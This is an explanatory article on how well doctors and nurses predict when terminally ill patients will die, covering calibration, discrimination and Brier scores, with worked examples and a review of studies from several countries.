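# How well clinicians forecast patient death, and what improves their calibration

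## What makes a forecast of death a good one?

Prognostication is forecasting the course of an illness, and in serious illness it mostly means forecasting how long the patient will live. A clinical prediction of survival is such a forecast made by a doctor or nurse from judgment, without a formula. Death is unusually well suited to the study of these judgments because it happens on a date that hardly anyone disputes, and researchers can compare the forecast with that date.

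Patients with advanced cancer and their families often ask for a prognosis. Chu, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer*, group their reasons as medical (whether to continue treatment), psychological (when to say goodbye) and social (how soon to put affairs in order). Knowing that the cancer is incurable is not usually enough for them to plan with. Clinicians also act on these forecasts. They often refer patients to specialist palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress without aiming at a cure, when they expect the patient to live less than a year and the patient has complex needs or wants the referral. In the United States, the public insurer Medicare pays for hospice care only once doctors certify that the patient probably has six months or less to live. In intensive care, the forecast affects the decision whether to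 continue life support.

Much of the vocabulary for judging forecasts comes from meteorology. The meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three kinds of goodness in a forecast, as described in the guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research. Consistency means the forecast matches what the forecaster believes, quality means it matches what happens, and value means it helps somebody decide. A doctor who privately expects two weeks but tells the family "a month or two" fails on consistency, regardless of when the patient dies. A forecast that a healthy twenty-year-old will survive the week has excellent quality but almost no value. Comparing forecasts with dates of death directly measures only quality.

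### Length of time, category, probability

The simplest answer to "how long?" is a temporal estimate, which is a length of time such as "six weeks". This is ambiguous, because six weeks may be the most likely survival time or the time by which half of all similar patients would be dead. The two can differ greatly when a few patients live much longer than the rest. A temporal estimate is also awkward to score, because somebody must decide how much error to allow (many researchers allow 33%).

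Categories are coarser temporal estimates, such as "days", "weeks", "months" or "two weeks to three months". The clinician is right if the patient dies within the chosen band. This means a forecast is wrong if the patient dies one day outside the band, even though the same forecast can be right for two patients who die two months apart.

A probabilistic estimate gives the chance that the patient will be alive, or dead, at a stated date, such as "a 70% chance of surviving two weeks". Only this format lets clinicians express their uncertainty as a number. Karres, Zwiers and colleagues (2022), in *Mortality Prediction in Hip Fracture Patients*, collected such estimates by having doctors mark a ten-centimetre line running from 0% to 100% probability of death.

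The surprise question is "Would you be surprised if this patient died within the next year?" Chu and colleagues explain that it was meant to prompt clinicians to think about palliative care and does not ask for a forecast as such. Researchers still score the yes-or-no answers against whether the patients died.

### Ranking patients and stating their risk

Suppose three doctors see the same ten patients and state each patient's risk of dying within 30 days. Four of the ten die, so the base rate, the share of the group who die, is 40%.

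Dr Adams gives a 20% chance of death to each of the four patients who go on to die and 0% to each of the six who live. Dr Brook knows that about four in ten such patients die, and so gives all ten 40%. Dr Clarke gives 60% to the five patients she judges sicker, three of whom die, and 20% to the other five, one of whom dies.

Discrimination is how well forecasts rank the patients who die above those who survive. Adams discriminates perfectly, and Brook does not discriminate at all. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 30% of patients given a 30% risk should die. Adams is poorly calibrated, because the ten forecasts add up to 0.8 expected deaths and four patients died. Brook's 40% exactly matches the death rate for the group. Clarke is also well calibrated, since 60% of the patients she gave a 60% risk died, as did 20% of those she gave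 a 20% risk, and she discriminates to some extent.

Which ability matters more depends on how the forecast is used. A hospice with four free beds could rely on Adams's list, but Brook's would not help. A family deciding whether to try another round of chemotherapy would be misled by Adams's "20% risk", which is badly wrong even though Adams ranked the patients as well as any doctor could.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also known as the C statistic. If every patient who died is paired with every patient who survived, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher stated risk, with ties counting as half. Four deaths and six survivors make 24 pairs. Adams orders all 24 correctly, for an AUROC of 1.0. Brook ties all 24 and gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Clarke orders 12 correctly, ties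 10 and reverses 2, so her AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) describes the same quantity as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen person without it.

The ROC curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of dying patients above it (the sensitivity) against the share of survivors above it (one minus the specificity). The curve depends only on the order of patients by predicted risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged.

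A likelihood ratio measures how much a prediction should change the odds of death, which are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. It is the share of dying patients who received the prediction, divided by the share of survivors who received it. For a yes-or-no prediction, this equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity), the formula given in *Likelihood ratios*, a primer for clinicians. Clarke gave 60% to three of the four patients who died (75%) and to two of the six who lived (33%), so the likelihood ratio is 2.25. The odds of death in the whole group are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying them by 2.25 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. In a healthier group with a base rate of 10%, the same forecast from Clarke would mean a risk of only 20%, provided she distinguished dying patients from survivors equally well.

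### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot shows the stated risk on the horizontal axis and the share of patients given that risk who died on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means that more patients died than the clinician predicted. This is optimism, a systematic tendency to predict longer survival or lower risk than occurs. Clarke's two points are on the diagonal, at 20% and 60%. Adams has one point at zero and another far above the diagonal, where the stated risk was 20% and all the patients died.

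Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four standards of calibration, from loosest to strictest. The first compares only the average stated risk with the overall death rate, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The second also checks the spread of the risks, using the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means the risks are too extreme, or too near 0% and 100%, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The third requires the death rate to match the stated risk at each level of risk, as shown on a calibration plot. The fourth requires a match for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unattainable. Brook's flat 40% meets the third standard but would fail the fourth if his older patients died more often than his younger ones.

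Many medical papers report a Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead of these measures. The test compares predicted and observed deaths within groups of patients and produces a single P value. The same paper advises against it because the P value doesn't show the size or direction of the error, and because the test often misses poor calibration in small samples.

### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way of marking weather forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to hedge, that is, to announce whatever would score best instead of what they believed. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. Lower is better. For Dr Clarke the sum runs as follows:

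- three patients given 60% who died: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 each, together 0.48
- two patients given 60% who lived: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 each, together 0.72
- one patient given 20% who died: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64
- four patients given 20% who lived: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 each, together 0.16

The total is 2.00, and dividing by ten patients gives 0.20. Brook scores 0.24 by the same method. Adams, who ranked the patients perfectly, scores 0.256, slightly worse than Brook, who gave every patient the same forecast.

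Brook's score follows a general rule that Hoessly (2025) proves in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. If a share p of the patients die and every patient gets the forecast p, each death contributes (1 − p)² and each survival p². The average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is 0.24 when p is 0.4, reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the patients die, and falls to 0.09 when one in ten dies. A Brier score of 0.10 would therefore be a fine result if half the patients die, but worse than forecasting 10% for everybody if one in ten dies.

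The skill score corrects for this:

skill score = 1 − Brier score / [p(1 − p)]

It is 1 for a forecaster who gives 100% to everyone who dies and 0% to everyone else, 0 for the base rate, and negative for anything worse than the base rate. Clarke's is 0.17, Brook's 0 and Adams's −0.07. (Brier's own formula added up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice the modern ones.)

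If a patient's true risk is q and the doctor states r, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The doctor controls only the second term, which is zero when r equals q, so hedging away from the true risk worsens the expected score. Even a doctor who knew every true risk would not score zero, because q(1 − q) remains. For a patient with a true risk of 10%, the best possible expected score is 0.09. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score whether the forecast is too high or too low, so one cannot tell from a Brier score whether a clinician is optimistic or pessimistic. That requires the calibration plot, or at least a comparison of the average forecast with the death rate.

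### Splitting the score

In 1973 Murphy showed that the Brier score divides into three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability", although a higher value means worse calibration. It is the average, over all patients, of the squared gap between the stated risk and the share of patients given that risk who died. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate. It is large when patients given different forecasts die at very different rates. Uncertainty is again p(1 − p), which depends only on the patients.

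Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, offers an easier way to understand calibration and resolution. Suppose we replace each of a doctor's forecasts with the death rate observed among the patients who received it. The calibration term is the resulting improvement in the Brier score. The resolution term is how much better the corrected forecasts score than forecasting the base rate for every patient. For Adams, the correction changes 20% to 100% and leaves 0% unchanged, which lowers her score from 0.256 to zero.

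| | Dr Adams | Dr Brook | Dr Clarke |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Calibration term | 0.256 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.256 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Skill score | −0.07 | 0 | 0.17 |

Adams's forecasts can be corrected with arithmetic. Anyone with a record of her past forecasts and their outcomes could convert her 20% into a much higher number without examining a single patient. This would not help Brook, because he gives every patient the same number, and adjusting it would not distinguish the patients more likely to die from the rest.

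A forecaster who is wrong at only one level of risk can still score worse than one who always states the base rate. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the example of a forecaster who faces six equally common levels of risk, from 5% to 55% in steps of ten points. The forecaster states the lower five exactly but says 100% when the true risk is 55%. The calibration term (0.034) exceeds the resolution term (0.029), so always forecasting the base rate of 30% would have scored better.

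Resolution is similar to discrimination but not identical. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who assigns 0% to everyone who has the event and 100% to everyone who does not. Resolution is at its maximum because the forecasts separate the two groups completely, but the AUROC is zero because they rank the groups in the wrong order.

A skill score near zero should also be interpreted carefully. If all ten patients had the same 40% risk, Brook's forecast would be the best possible. For this reason, Hoessly warns against calling a forecaster uninformative based on such a score alone, and against comparing Brier scores between different groups of patients.

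### Why one death settles nothing

Suppose one of Dr Clarke's patients dies after she forecast a 60% risk of death. Her forecast allowed for both death and survival. A colleague who had forecast 90% would get a better score on this patient, 0.01 against her 0.16, but the true risk could still have been 60%, since death was the more likely outcome at that risk too. Nobody can observe one patient's true risk, because the patient lives or dies only once. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

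The remedy is to collect many patients who received the same figure. If five patients each have a true risk of 60%, exactly three of them will die only about 35% of the time, and two or fewer will die about 32% of the time. Among a hundred such patients, the number of deaths will be between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time, a range too wide to distinguish a true risk of 60% from one of 55%. For a precise calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not. A clinician who wrote down 40 forecasts a year would need at least ten years to reach that minimum.

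## How wrong are estimates of remaining life in terminal illness?

*Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000) compared 468 survival estimates from 343 doctors with the patients' dates of death. Five outpatient hospice programmes in Chicago notified the researchers of every patient they admitted over 130 consecutive days in 1996, and the researchers telephoned each patient's referring doctor to ask how long the patient had to live. The doctors gave their best guesses to the researchers, not the patients, so they had little reason to soften them. About two thirds of the patients had cancer, and median survival was 24 days.

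Christakis and Lamont counted an estimate as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as the doctor had said. An estimate of 90 days was therefore accurate if the patient died between about day 60 and day 120. By this rule, 20% of the estimates were accurate, 63% were too long and 17% were too short. When they widened the range to between half and double the estimate, 34% were accurate, 55% too long and 11% too short. 46% of the patients died at least a month before the predicted date, and 13% died at least a month after it. The ratio of estimated to actual survival averaged 5.3, which is the source of the claim that doctors overestimate survival fivefold.

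The sample leaves out 51 patients who died before the hospices notified the researchers and 66 who died before the researchers reached their doctors. Many of these patients probably died sooner than their doctors expected, so including them might have raised the share of estimates that were too long.

Few characteristics of the doctors were associated with better forecasts. The quarter with the most years in practice did best, with 63% lower odds than other doctors of overestimating survival rather than estimating it accurately, and 78% lower odds of underestimating it. This result appeared only after statistical adjustment for other differences, and it is imprecise (the 63% could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 81%). Specialists in internal medicine other than oncologists were accurate only 10% of the time, compared with 23% for oncologists and 27% for family doctors. Three quarters of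 the doctors described themselves as optimists, but this had no clear relation to their accuracy. Doctors who had known the patient longer made more errors, and their odds of underestimating survival were 12% higher for each extra year.

### What would a perfect forecaster score?

An accuracy of 20% is hard to judge without a comparison. If the risk of dying among similar patients stays the same from day to day, their survival follows an exponential distribution. Half the patients die within the median survival time, half of the remainder die within the next period of the same length, and so on, so the share still alive after x times the median is 2^(−x).

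Dr Davies knows the median for every patient exactly, and states it. After 0.67 times the median, 62.9% of her patients are alive, and after 1.33 times the median, 39.8% are. Only the 23.1% who die in between count as accurate estimates. It makes no difference whether the median is two weeks or two years. (Christakis and Lamont describe their rule in two ways. Their methods section divides actual by estimated survival, as here, but their results section compares the estimate with 0.67 to 1.33 times the actual survival. By that version Davies would be accurate for 24%.)

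The clinician might instead state the mean survival time. If survival times follow an exponential distribution, a few long survivors raise the mean to 1.44 times the median. About 63% of her patients would then die earlier than she predicted, even though she gave their average survival correctly.

| | Within 33% | Too long | Too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies states the median | 23% | 37% | 40% |
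| Davies states the mean | 25% | 49% | 26% |
| Davies states twice the median | 24% | 60% | 16% |
| Chicago doctors | 20% | 63% | 17% |

The Chicago doctors' low accuracy therefore mostly reflects how unpredictable death is. The evidence that they were optimistic is that their overestimates outnumbered their underestimates by much more than if they had stated the mean. The imbalance is similar to what would result if Davies doubled every median.

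Such doubling barely changes a doctor's score under the "within 33%" rule. The rule even rewards some exaggeration, since Davies would score best by stating about one and a half times the median. That gives doctors who want a good score a reason to overstate survival, the kind of incentive Brier designed his score to remove. *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer* recounts that the psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes, who had published a study of such estimates in 1972, once remarked that dividing all the predictions by two would have made them marginally more accurate. Davies's figures suggest why the gain would be so small.

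Doubling explains only part of the error in Chicago. If an estimate counts as accurate when the patient survives between half and twice as long as predicted, Davies is accurate 46% of the time when stating the median and 44% when stating twice the median. The Chicago doctors were accurate only 34% of the time, so their estimates must also have been scattered in ways that no single multiplier could correct.

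Chu and colleagues raise a different objection, that the rule allows less error as death approaches. A forecast of three days can be wrong if the patient dies within 48 hours, while a forecast of three months can be right if the patient dies four weeks early. It is unclear which error would matter more to a family.

A group of oncologists in Sydney came close to being real versions of Dr Davies. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked them to estimate the median survival of a group of patients similar to each new patient. The 102 patients had incurable cancer but were at an earlier stage than hospice patients. Their survival closely followed an exponential curve, with a median of 12 months. The oncologists were well calibrated, since exactly half of the patients lived at least as long as estimated, but they were usually wrong about individuals.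 Only 29% of the estimates met the 33% rule, while 35% were too long and 39% too short (the published shares add up to 103%). Only one patient in twenty died within a month of the predicted time.

Stockler and colleagues concluded that doctors should estimate survival as a range. If survival times follow an exponential distribution, about half of patients live for between half and double the median, about 10% live for less than a sixth of it, and about 10% live for more than three to four times as long. A doctor who expects a median of six months could say that about half of such patients live for between three months and a year.

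More than 23% of estimates can fall within 33% if doctors can divide patients into groups whose members die at more similar times, because survival within each group will then vary less than the exponential distribution implies. In several of the cohorts described below, estimates did better than Davies on this rule but were still optimistic.

### Where the fivefold figure comes from

Averaging ratios gives great weight to patients who die within days. If a patient is predicted to live 60 days, the ratio is 30 if they die on day 2 but only 0.5 if they live for 120 days. If Davies correctly stated a median of 24 days for every patient, her ratios would still average about 2.5, counting a death on the first day as one day of survival. Roughly half of the fivefold figure would therefore arise without any optimism.

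Christakis and Lamont also found that the average ratio varied with the length of the estimate, from 1.9 for patients given 30 days or less to 18.7 for patients given more than 180 days. (Their table labels these numbers as percentage overestimates, but the numbers agree with the overall 5.3 only if read as ratios.) A doctor who correctly stated a median of 15 days would have an average ratio of about 2.2, and one who correctly stated 180 days would have about 3.9. The short forecasts were therefore about as good as could be expected, and the optimism was mostly in the long ones.

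They also grouped patients by actual survival, which is more likely to mislead. The ratio averaged 8.0 for patients who died within 30 days and 0.7 for those who lived beyond 180. Even Davies's estimates would show this pattern, because patients who die early are the ones whose estimates prove too long.

### Too long, but in roughly the right order

*A systematic review of physicians' survival predictions in terminally ill cancer patients* (Glare, Virik and colleagues, 2003) pooled 1,563 estimates from eight studies, including those for the cancer patients from Chicago. The median estimate was 42 days, and the median survival was 29 days. A quarter of the estimates were within a week of the actual survival, and 61% were within four weeks. Another 27% were at least four weeks too long, and 12% were at least four weeks too short.

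In the pooled data, for estimates of up to six months, no more than a quarter of patients outlived the estimate. About half of patients should outlive a true median, and 37% should outlive a true mean if survival times follow an exponential distribution. This is strong evidence that the estimates were optimistic, whichever kind of average the doctors had in mind.

The same doctors ranked their patients fairly well. The rank correlation between estimated and actual survival was 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. Median survival rose steadily with the estimate up to about six months, beyond which the estimate had no predictive value. In two Italian studies with 981 patients, the doctor's estimate alone explained 51% of the variation in survival (measured on a logarithmic scale). The patient's symptoms, treatments and activity level together explained 35%. Adding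 them to the doctor's estimate raised the share explained only to 54%, so doctors had evidently taken most of that information into account already.

As Glare and colleagues also say, the estimates discriminated but were poorly calibrated. The contrast is sharper in *How different are accuracies of clinicians’ prediction of survival by assessment methods?*, which covers 2,571 patients newly admitted to palliative care units in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Only 29% of the doctors' estimates fell within 33% of actual survival, while 49% were too long and 22% too short. Yet the same estimates had an AUROC of 0.86 for death within seven days and 0.82 for death within 30 days. The doctors expected 17% of the patients to die within a week, and 25% did. They expected 70% to die within 30 days, and 66% did. Slightly more patients therefore survived 30 days than the doctors expected, even though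 nearly half of the individual estimates were too long.

In the pooled figures, survival was typically about 30% shorter than the estimate, so one could multiply every estimate by 0.7, much as simple arithmetic corrected Dr Adams's forecasts in the previous section. Glare and colleagues advise against this, and their eight studies differ too much for a single multiplier to work well. In a British study from 1987, the median estimate was 56 days and the median survival was 14, so multiplying by 0.7 would still leave an estimate of 39 days. In another from 1985, the median estimate was 81 days and the median survival was 120, so the correction would make a pessimistic forecast worse. Doctors need a correction based on their own past accuracy with similar patients.

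About two thirds of the pooled estimates also came from just three Italian studies, so the pooled figures are less broadly based than the number of studies suggests. Glare and colleagues judged all eight studies to be at some risk of bias and four to be at high risk. One of their concerns was that the doctor making the forecast was often also treating the patient, and could affect how long the patient lived.

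*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) extended the search to all diagnoses and health professions, and found 42 studies with over 12,000 estimates. When clinicians chose among categories of survival time, they were right between 23% and 78% of the time, depending on the study. The number of categories explains little of this range. Accuracy was 78% and 32% in two studies with two categories, and 73% and 34% in two studies with seven.

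For estimates given as a length of time, White and colleagues compared the median estimate with the median survival in each study. Thirteen comparisons showed overestimates and five showed underestimates, though some differences were only a day or two. Pooling the data would have given a median estimate of 44 days against a median survival of 25, but they considered the studies too different for that result to be reliable. Comparing medians can also hide large errors, because a doctor's estimates can be months too high for one patient and months too low for another while the medians still match.

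White and colleagues report estimates ranging from 86 days too short to 93 days too long, but they seem to have reversed the direction of the 86-day error. That figure comes from a 2005 study by Chow and colleagues of 739 patients receiving palliative radiotherapy in Toronto. *Are we better a decade later in the accuracy of survival prediction* (2018), a follow-up from the same clinic, gives the original result as an average overestimate of 12.3 weeks, which is 86 days. Without this entry, the largest underestimate in White and colleagues' table is 14 days.

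No profession was consistently better than the others at estimating survival. Of the 17 studies that compared groups of clinicians, seven found no difference, and the rest had conflicting results about which group was best.

### How widespread is the optimism?

Large cohorts that neither review includes mostly show the same pattern. Amano and colleagues followed 2,036 patients with advanced cancer across 58 Japanese palliative care services. Chu and colleagues report that 35% of the doctors' estimates were within 33% of actual survival, 45% were too long and 20% were too short. The rank correlation between estimated and actual survival was 0.69. These doctors were accurate more often than those in Chicago and overestimated less often. Their split between long and short estimates is not far from what Davies would get by stating the mean, so some of their apparent optimism could come from understanding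 the question differently.

Shahzad, Baracos and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary clinical prediction of survival of patients attending Palliative Radiation Oncology*, collected 2,776 survival estimates made between 2010 and 2014 by clinicians from 11 professional groups at a cancer centre in Edmonton, Canada. Some of the clinicians worked in a palliative radiotherapy clinic and others in a clinic for pain and other symptoms. An estimate counted as correct if it was within either 30 days or 30% of actual survival. Of the estimates, 31% were correct, 47% were too long and 22% were too short. Every group overestimated survival on the whole. Palliative care physicians were correct 41% of the time and pharmacists 21%, but the two groups worked in different clinics and saw different patients. Of 47 patients who died within two weeks, nine had received an estimate of six months or more.

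In the Netherlands, ten head and neck surgeons and radiotherapists did worse. Hoesseini, Offerman and colleagues (2020), in *Physicians’ clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients*, counted an estimate as correct if it was within 25% or two weeks of actual survival. Of 191 estimates, 18% were correct, 59% were too long and 23% were too short. The correlation between estimated and actual survival was 0.04, which suggests that the doctors could hardly tell which patients would live longer, although a few very long survivors can distort this type of correlation.

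The doctors' median estimate was 20 weeks for patients who died sooner than estimated, for those who lived longer, and for those whose estimate was correct. Median survival in these groups was 6, 35 and 23 weeks, respectively. An earlier study had reported a mean survival of five months for such patients, and Hoesseini and colleagues suspect that the doctors had this figure in mind. If so, they made the same mistake as Davies by stating the mean, and the figure was also too high for their patients, whose median survival was 12 weeks. The doctors were correct for eight of the 66 patients who lived six weeks or less. Doctors who give nearly everyone 20 weeks are bound to be wrong about patients who die within six, so this result doesn't necessarily show that accuracy worsens near death, as Hoesseini and colleagues infer.

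In the follow-up study from Toronto, 172 patients survived a median of 13 weeks, and the estimates were a median of 14 weeks too long. For patients who lived longer than a year, the average error was almost zero. If the estimates had been calibrated, these patients should have outlived them by a wide margin, so the estimates must have been far too long for the patients as a group.

Most of this evidence concerns cancer. The largest cohort with other diseases comes from London, where clinicians are asked to record a likely prognosis in an urgent care register so that ambulance crews and other services can see it. *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life* (Orlovic, Droney and colleagues, 2023) analysed the records of 98,187 people. Clinicians chose the right category (days, weeks, months, or a year or more) for 62% of them. The forecast was too long for 23% and too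 short for 15%. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, doctors and nurses who agreed on a forecast of "days", "weeks" or "months or longer" were right at almost the same rate.

The clinicians' 62% accuracy in the London data was only slightly better than they would have achieved by writing "a year or more" on every record, because 59% of the people fell into that category. They were right about 74% of the people they gave days and 83% of those they gave a year or more, but only 32% of those they gave weeks or months. Their estimates still distinguished well between shorter and longer survival, with median survival of 4 days for people given "days", 24 days for "weeks", 146 days for "months" and 639 days for "a year or more". The records ran up to December 2020, and nearly half of the people were still alive when the researchers extracted the data in April 2021, so the final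 length of survival was unknown for some.

The direction of error depended on the disease. Among people with cancer whom clinicians expected to live for "months", 39% died sooner and 23% lived for more than a year. Among people with dementia or frailty who received the same forecast, 21% died sooner and 54% lived for more than a year. Clinicians' forecasts can therefore be too optimistic for people with cancer but too pessimistic for patients who decline slowly.

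### How patients enter the studies

Cancer doctors can also underestimate survival. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, asked eight South Korean oncologists to estimate how long 200 outpatients would live. The estimates were accurate for 67 patients, too short for 87 and too long for 46. Median survival was 7.6 months, much longer than in a hospice. The AUROC was about 0.8 at every time point tested, from 12 to 48 weeks, so these doctors ranked patients about as well as the optimistic doctors in East Asian palliative care units did.

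The enrolment rule in this study favoured short estimates. Kim and colleagues enrolled only people whom the oncologist expected to live for at least a month but less than a year. The rule would exclude a patient given two years, even if that estimate was far too hopeful, but admit a patient given ten months who went on to live for three years. Of the 200 patients enrolled, 64 lived for more than a year. The rule would produce some excess of underestimates even if the oncologists did not tend to underestimate survival across all their patients. Kim and colleagues also suggest that newer cancer drugs may have lengthened some patients' lives beyond what the oncologists expected.

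Other doctors who saw patients earlier in their illness, including the Sydney oncologists, also made more balanced errors. Stockler and colleagues cite another study, of 39 patients with a median survival of 14 months, in which 38% of estimates were too long and 31% too short. In *How well do neurosurgeons predict survival in patients with high-grade glioma?*, surgeons who had just operated on 199 patients with aggressive brain tumours chose a survival category that was too long for 34% of patients and too short for 26%. Much of the strongest evidence of optimism comes from patients within weeks of death.

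Hospice samples exclude patients whom doctors expect to live long. A patient who is expected to live two years but dies suddenly within a month may never reach a hospice, so researchers miss an extreme overestimate. They also miss underestimates, such as a patient who is given one year and lives for three. The patients in these samples are mostly very close to death, which leaves more room for overestimates than underestimates. An estimate for somebody who lives 24 days can be at most 24 days too short, but many months too long. The 63% in Chicago therefore describes patients whom doctors had already referred to a hospice, and may not hold for everyone with an incurable illness.

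Eligibility rules do not make the forecasts behind them precise. In the Netherlands, patients qualified for a publicly insured package of end-of-life care if a doctor expected them to live less than 90 days. *Appropriate Timing of End-of-Life Care* reports that 87.6% of those who received it between 2009 and 2014 died within three months. Their median survival was 15 days, so many received this care only at the very end of life. Patients qualified whether their doctor expected them to live two weeks or eleven, so we cannot tell from the 87.6% figure whether doctors were optimistic.

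Researchers narrow the sample further when they require a date of death, because this excludes patients who are still alive, and those patients are the most likely to have received too short an estimate. The Toronto follow-up required one, and so did *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index* (2026). Its hospital cohort had 620 patients who had stopped cancer treatment and were receiving only supportive care, and the researchers could score the forecasts for 357 of them. For the rest, they could not establish the outcome or date of death in 108 cases, found no forecast in the notes in 36, and could not turn the recorded wording into a number in 119. The Sydney oncologists also left the question blank for half of their eligible patients, and Stockler and colleagues thought the patients they did answer for were probably easier to predict.

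## Does asking for a probability give better forecasts?

Most of the forecasts described so far were lengths of time or categories, which don't show how sure the doctor is. Probabilities do, and researchers can check their calibration directly. But clinicians don't necessarily know more about the patient when they answer with a percentage.

In the Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2), the same clinicians made several kinds of forecast. The study was mainly a test of a set of prognostic models, but *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* analyses the forecasts that doctors and nurses made from judgment. The 1,833 patients had incurable cancer and had recently come under palliative care in England or Wales. Their median survival was 45 days.

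A doctor and a nurse independently answered the same questions about each patient. They first estimated survival as "days" (under two weeks), "weeks" (two to seven weeks) or "months" (two months or more). Next they chose a narrower band, such as "more than two to three weeks". Finally they gave the probability that the patient would survive 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 days. Everyone answered in this order, so the earlier answers may have influenced the probabilities.

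The researchers did not record the clinicians' names but estimate that 431 doctors and 777 nurses took part. That is about four patients per doctor and two or three per nurse, far too few to judge any individual's calibration. Most of the clinicians had known the patient for less than a week, and 13% of the doctors' forecasts were for patients they had never met.

### Optimistic in categories, slightly pessimistic in percentages

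If the doctor and nurse chose different broad categories, they discussed the patient and agreed on one. These agreed forecasts were right for 61.9% of patients, too long for 503 and too short for 194. The paper compares the 61.9% with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three categories. Forecasting "months" for every patient is a harder baseline to beat, as it would have been right 45% of the time.

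In the narrower bands, doctors were right for 32% of patients and nurses for 34%. Predicting "more than 12 weeks" for every patient would have been right for 35%.

The doctors' probabilities look much better than the survival categories they had agreed on with the nurses, which overestimated survival more than twice as often as they underestimated it. On average, doctors gave patients a 58.2% chance of surviving 30 days, and 60.3% survived, so the probabilities were slightly pessimistic.

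Both results can be true even if doctors' beliefs don't change. Suppose a doctor correctly believes that each of 100 patients has a 30% chance of dying within two weeks, a 50% chance of living for weeks and a 20% chance of living for months. "Weeks" is the most likely category for every patient, so the doctor forecasts it each time. Fifty of these forecasts will be right, 30 too long and 20 too short, so the doctor will look optimistic even though the probabilities are correct. Forecasting "weeks" leaves out the 30% risk of an early death, which an average of the probabilities includes.

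The PiPS2 categories fit this explanation. Clinicians placed only 188 patients in "days", but 405 died within two weeks. Yet in each of the three categories, the predicted outcome was the most common one. Of the 696 patients placed in "weeks", for example, 321 lived for weeks, 215 died sooner and 160 lived longer. Moving a whole category up or down would therefore have made the forecasts less accurate. One would expect this if clinicians had a fair idea of the risks and chose the most likely category, although some may also have been optimistic.

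The difference is clearest in forecasts of death within a week, because the comparison involves the same doctors answering alone. They expected 122 patients to die within a week, and 94 did, so the forecast was right 77% of the time (positive predictive value). But 251 patients died that week, and the doctors had identified only 37% of them (sensitivity). The figures for nurses were 79% and 35%. Doctors had expected 49 of the 251 to die in the second week and 11 to live more than 12 weeks.

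A doctor's forecast of death within a week was still strong evidence. Doctors made that forecast for only 28 of the 1,582 patients who survived the week, and its likelihood ratio was about 21.

The doctors' average forecast was a 16.8% chance of dying within seven days, which implies about 308 deaths among the 1,833 patients. They wrote "a week or less" for only 122 patients, and 251 died. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 35% chance of dying this week will not write "a week or less", but a hundred such patients add 35 deaths to the expected total. Anyone who planned hospice beds from the 122 patients would have expected about half as many deaths as occurred.

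The paper suggests reading a forecast of "three weeks" as an upper limit, because families and services usually need to know by when a death is likely. Doctors predicted that 335 patients would live three weeks or less. The paper reports that 226 of them (67%) died within three weeks, but this count omits patients who outlived their forecast and still died within three weeks. With those patients included, the total from the paper's table is 257 (77%).

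### Why matching averages prove little

Dr Brook gave every patient the base rate, so the average forecast matched the death rate exactly, but the forecasts did not distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The average can also match when the stated risks are wrong. Suppose a doctor gives 100 patients a 30% risk of death and another 100 a 50% risk. If 10 of the first group and 70 of the second die, the average forecast and the death rate are both 40%, but the forecast for each group is wrong by 20 percentage points.

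An accurate average doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for individual patients, as the nurses in PiPS2 show. Their average forecast of 30-day survival was 59.8%, closer to the observed 60.3% than the doctors' 58.2%. But their forecasts for individual patients were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.192, clearly worse than the doctors' 0.169.

The average forecasts were also less accurate at short range than they look. Doctors gave patients, on average, a 95.5% chance of surviving the first day, and 97.5% survived. That means they predicted a 4.5% risk of death when 2.5% of patients died, overstating the risk by a factor of 1.8.

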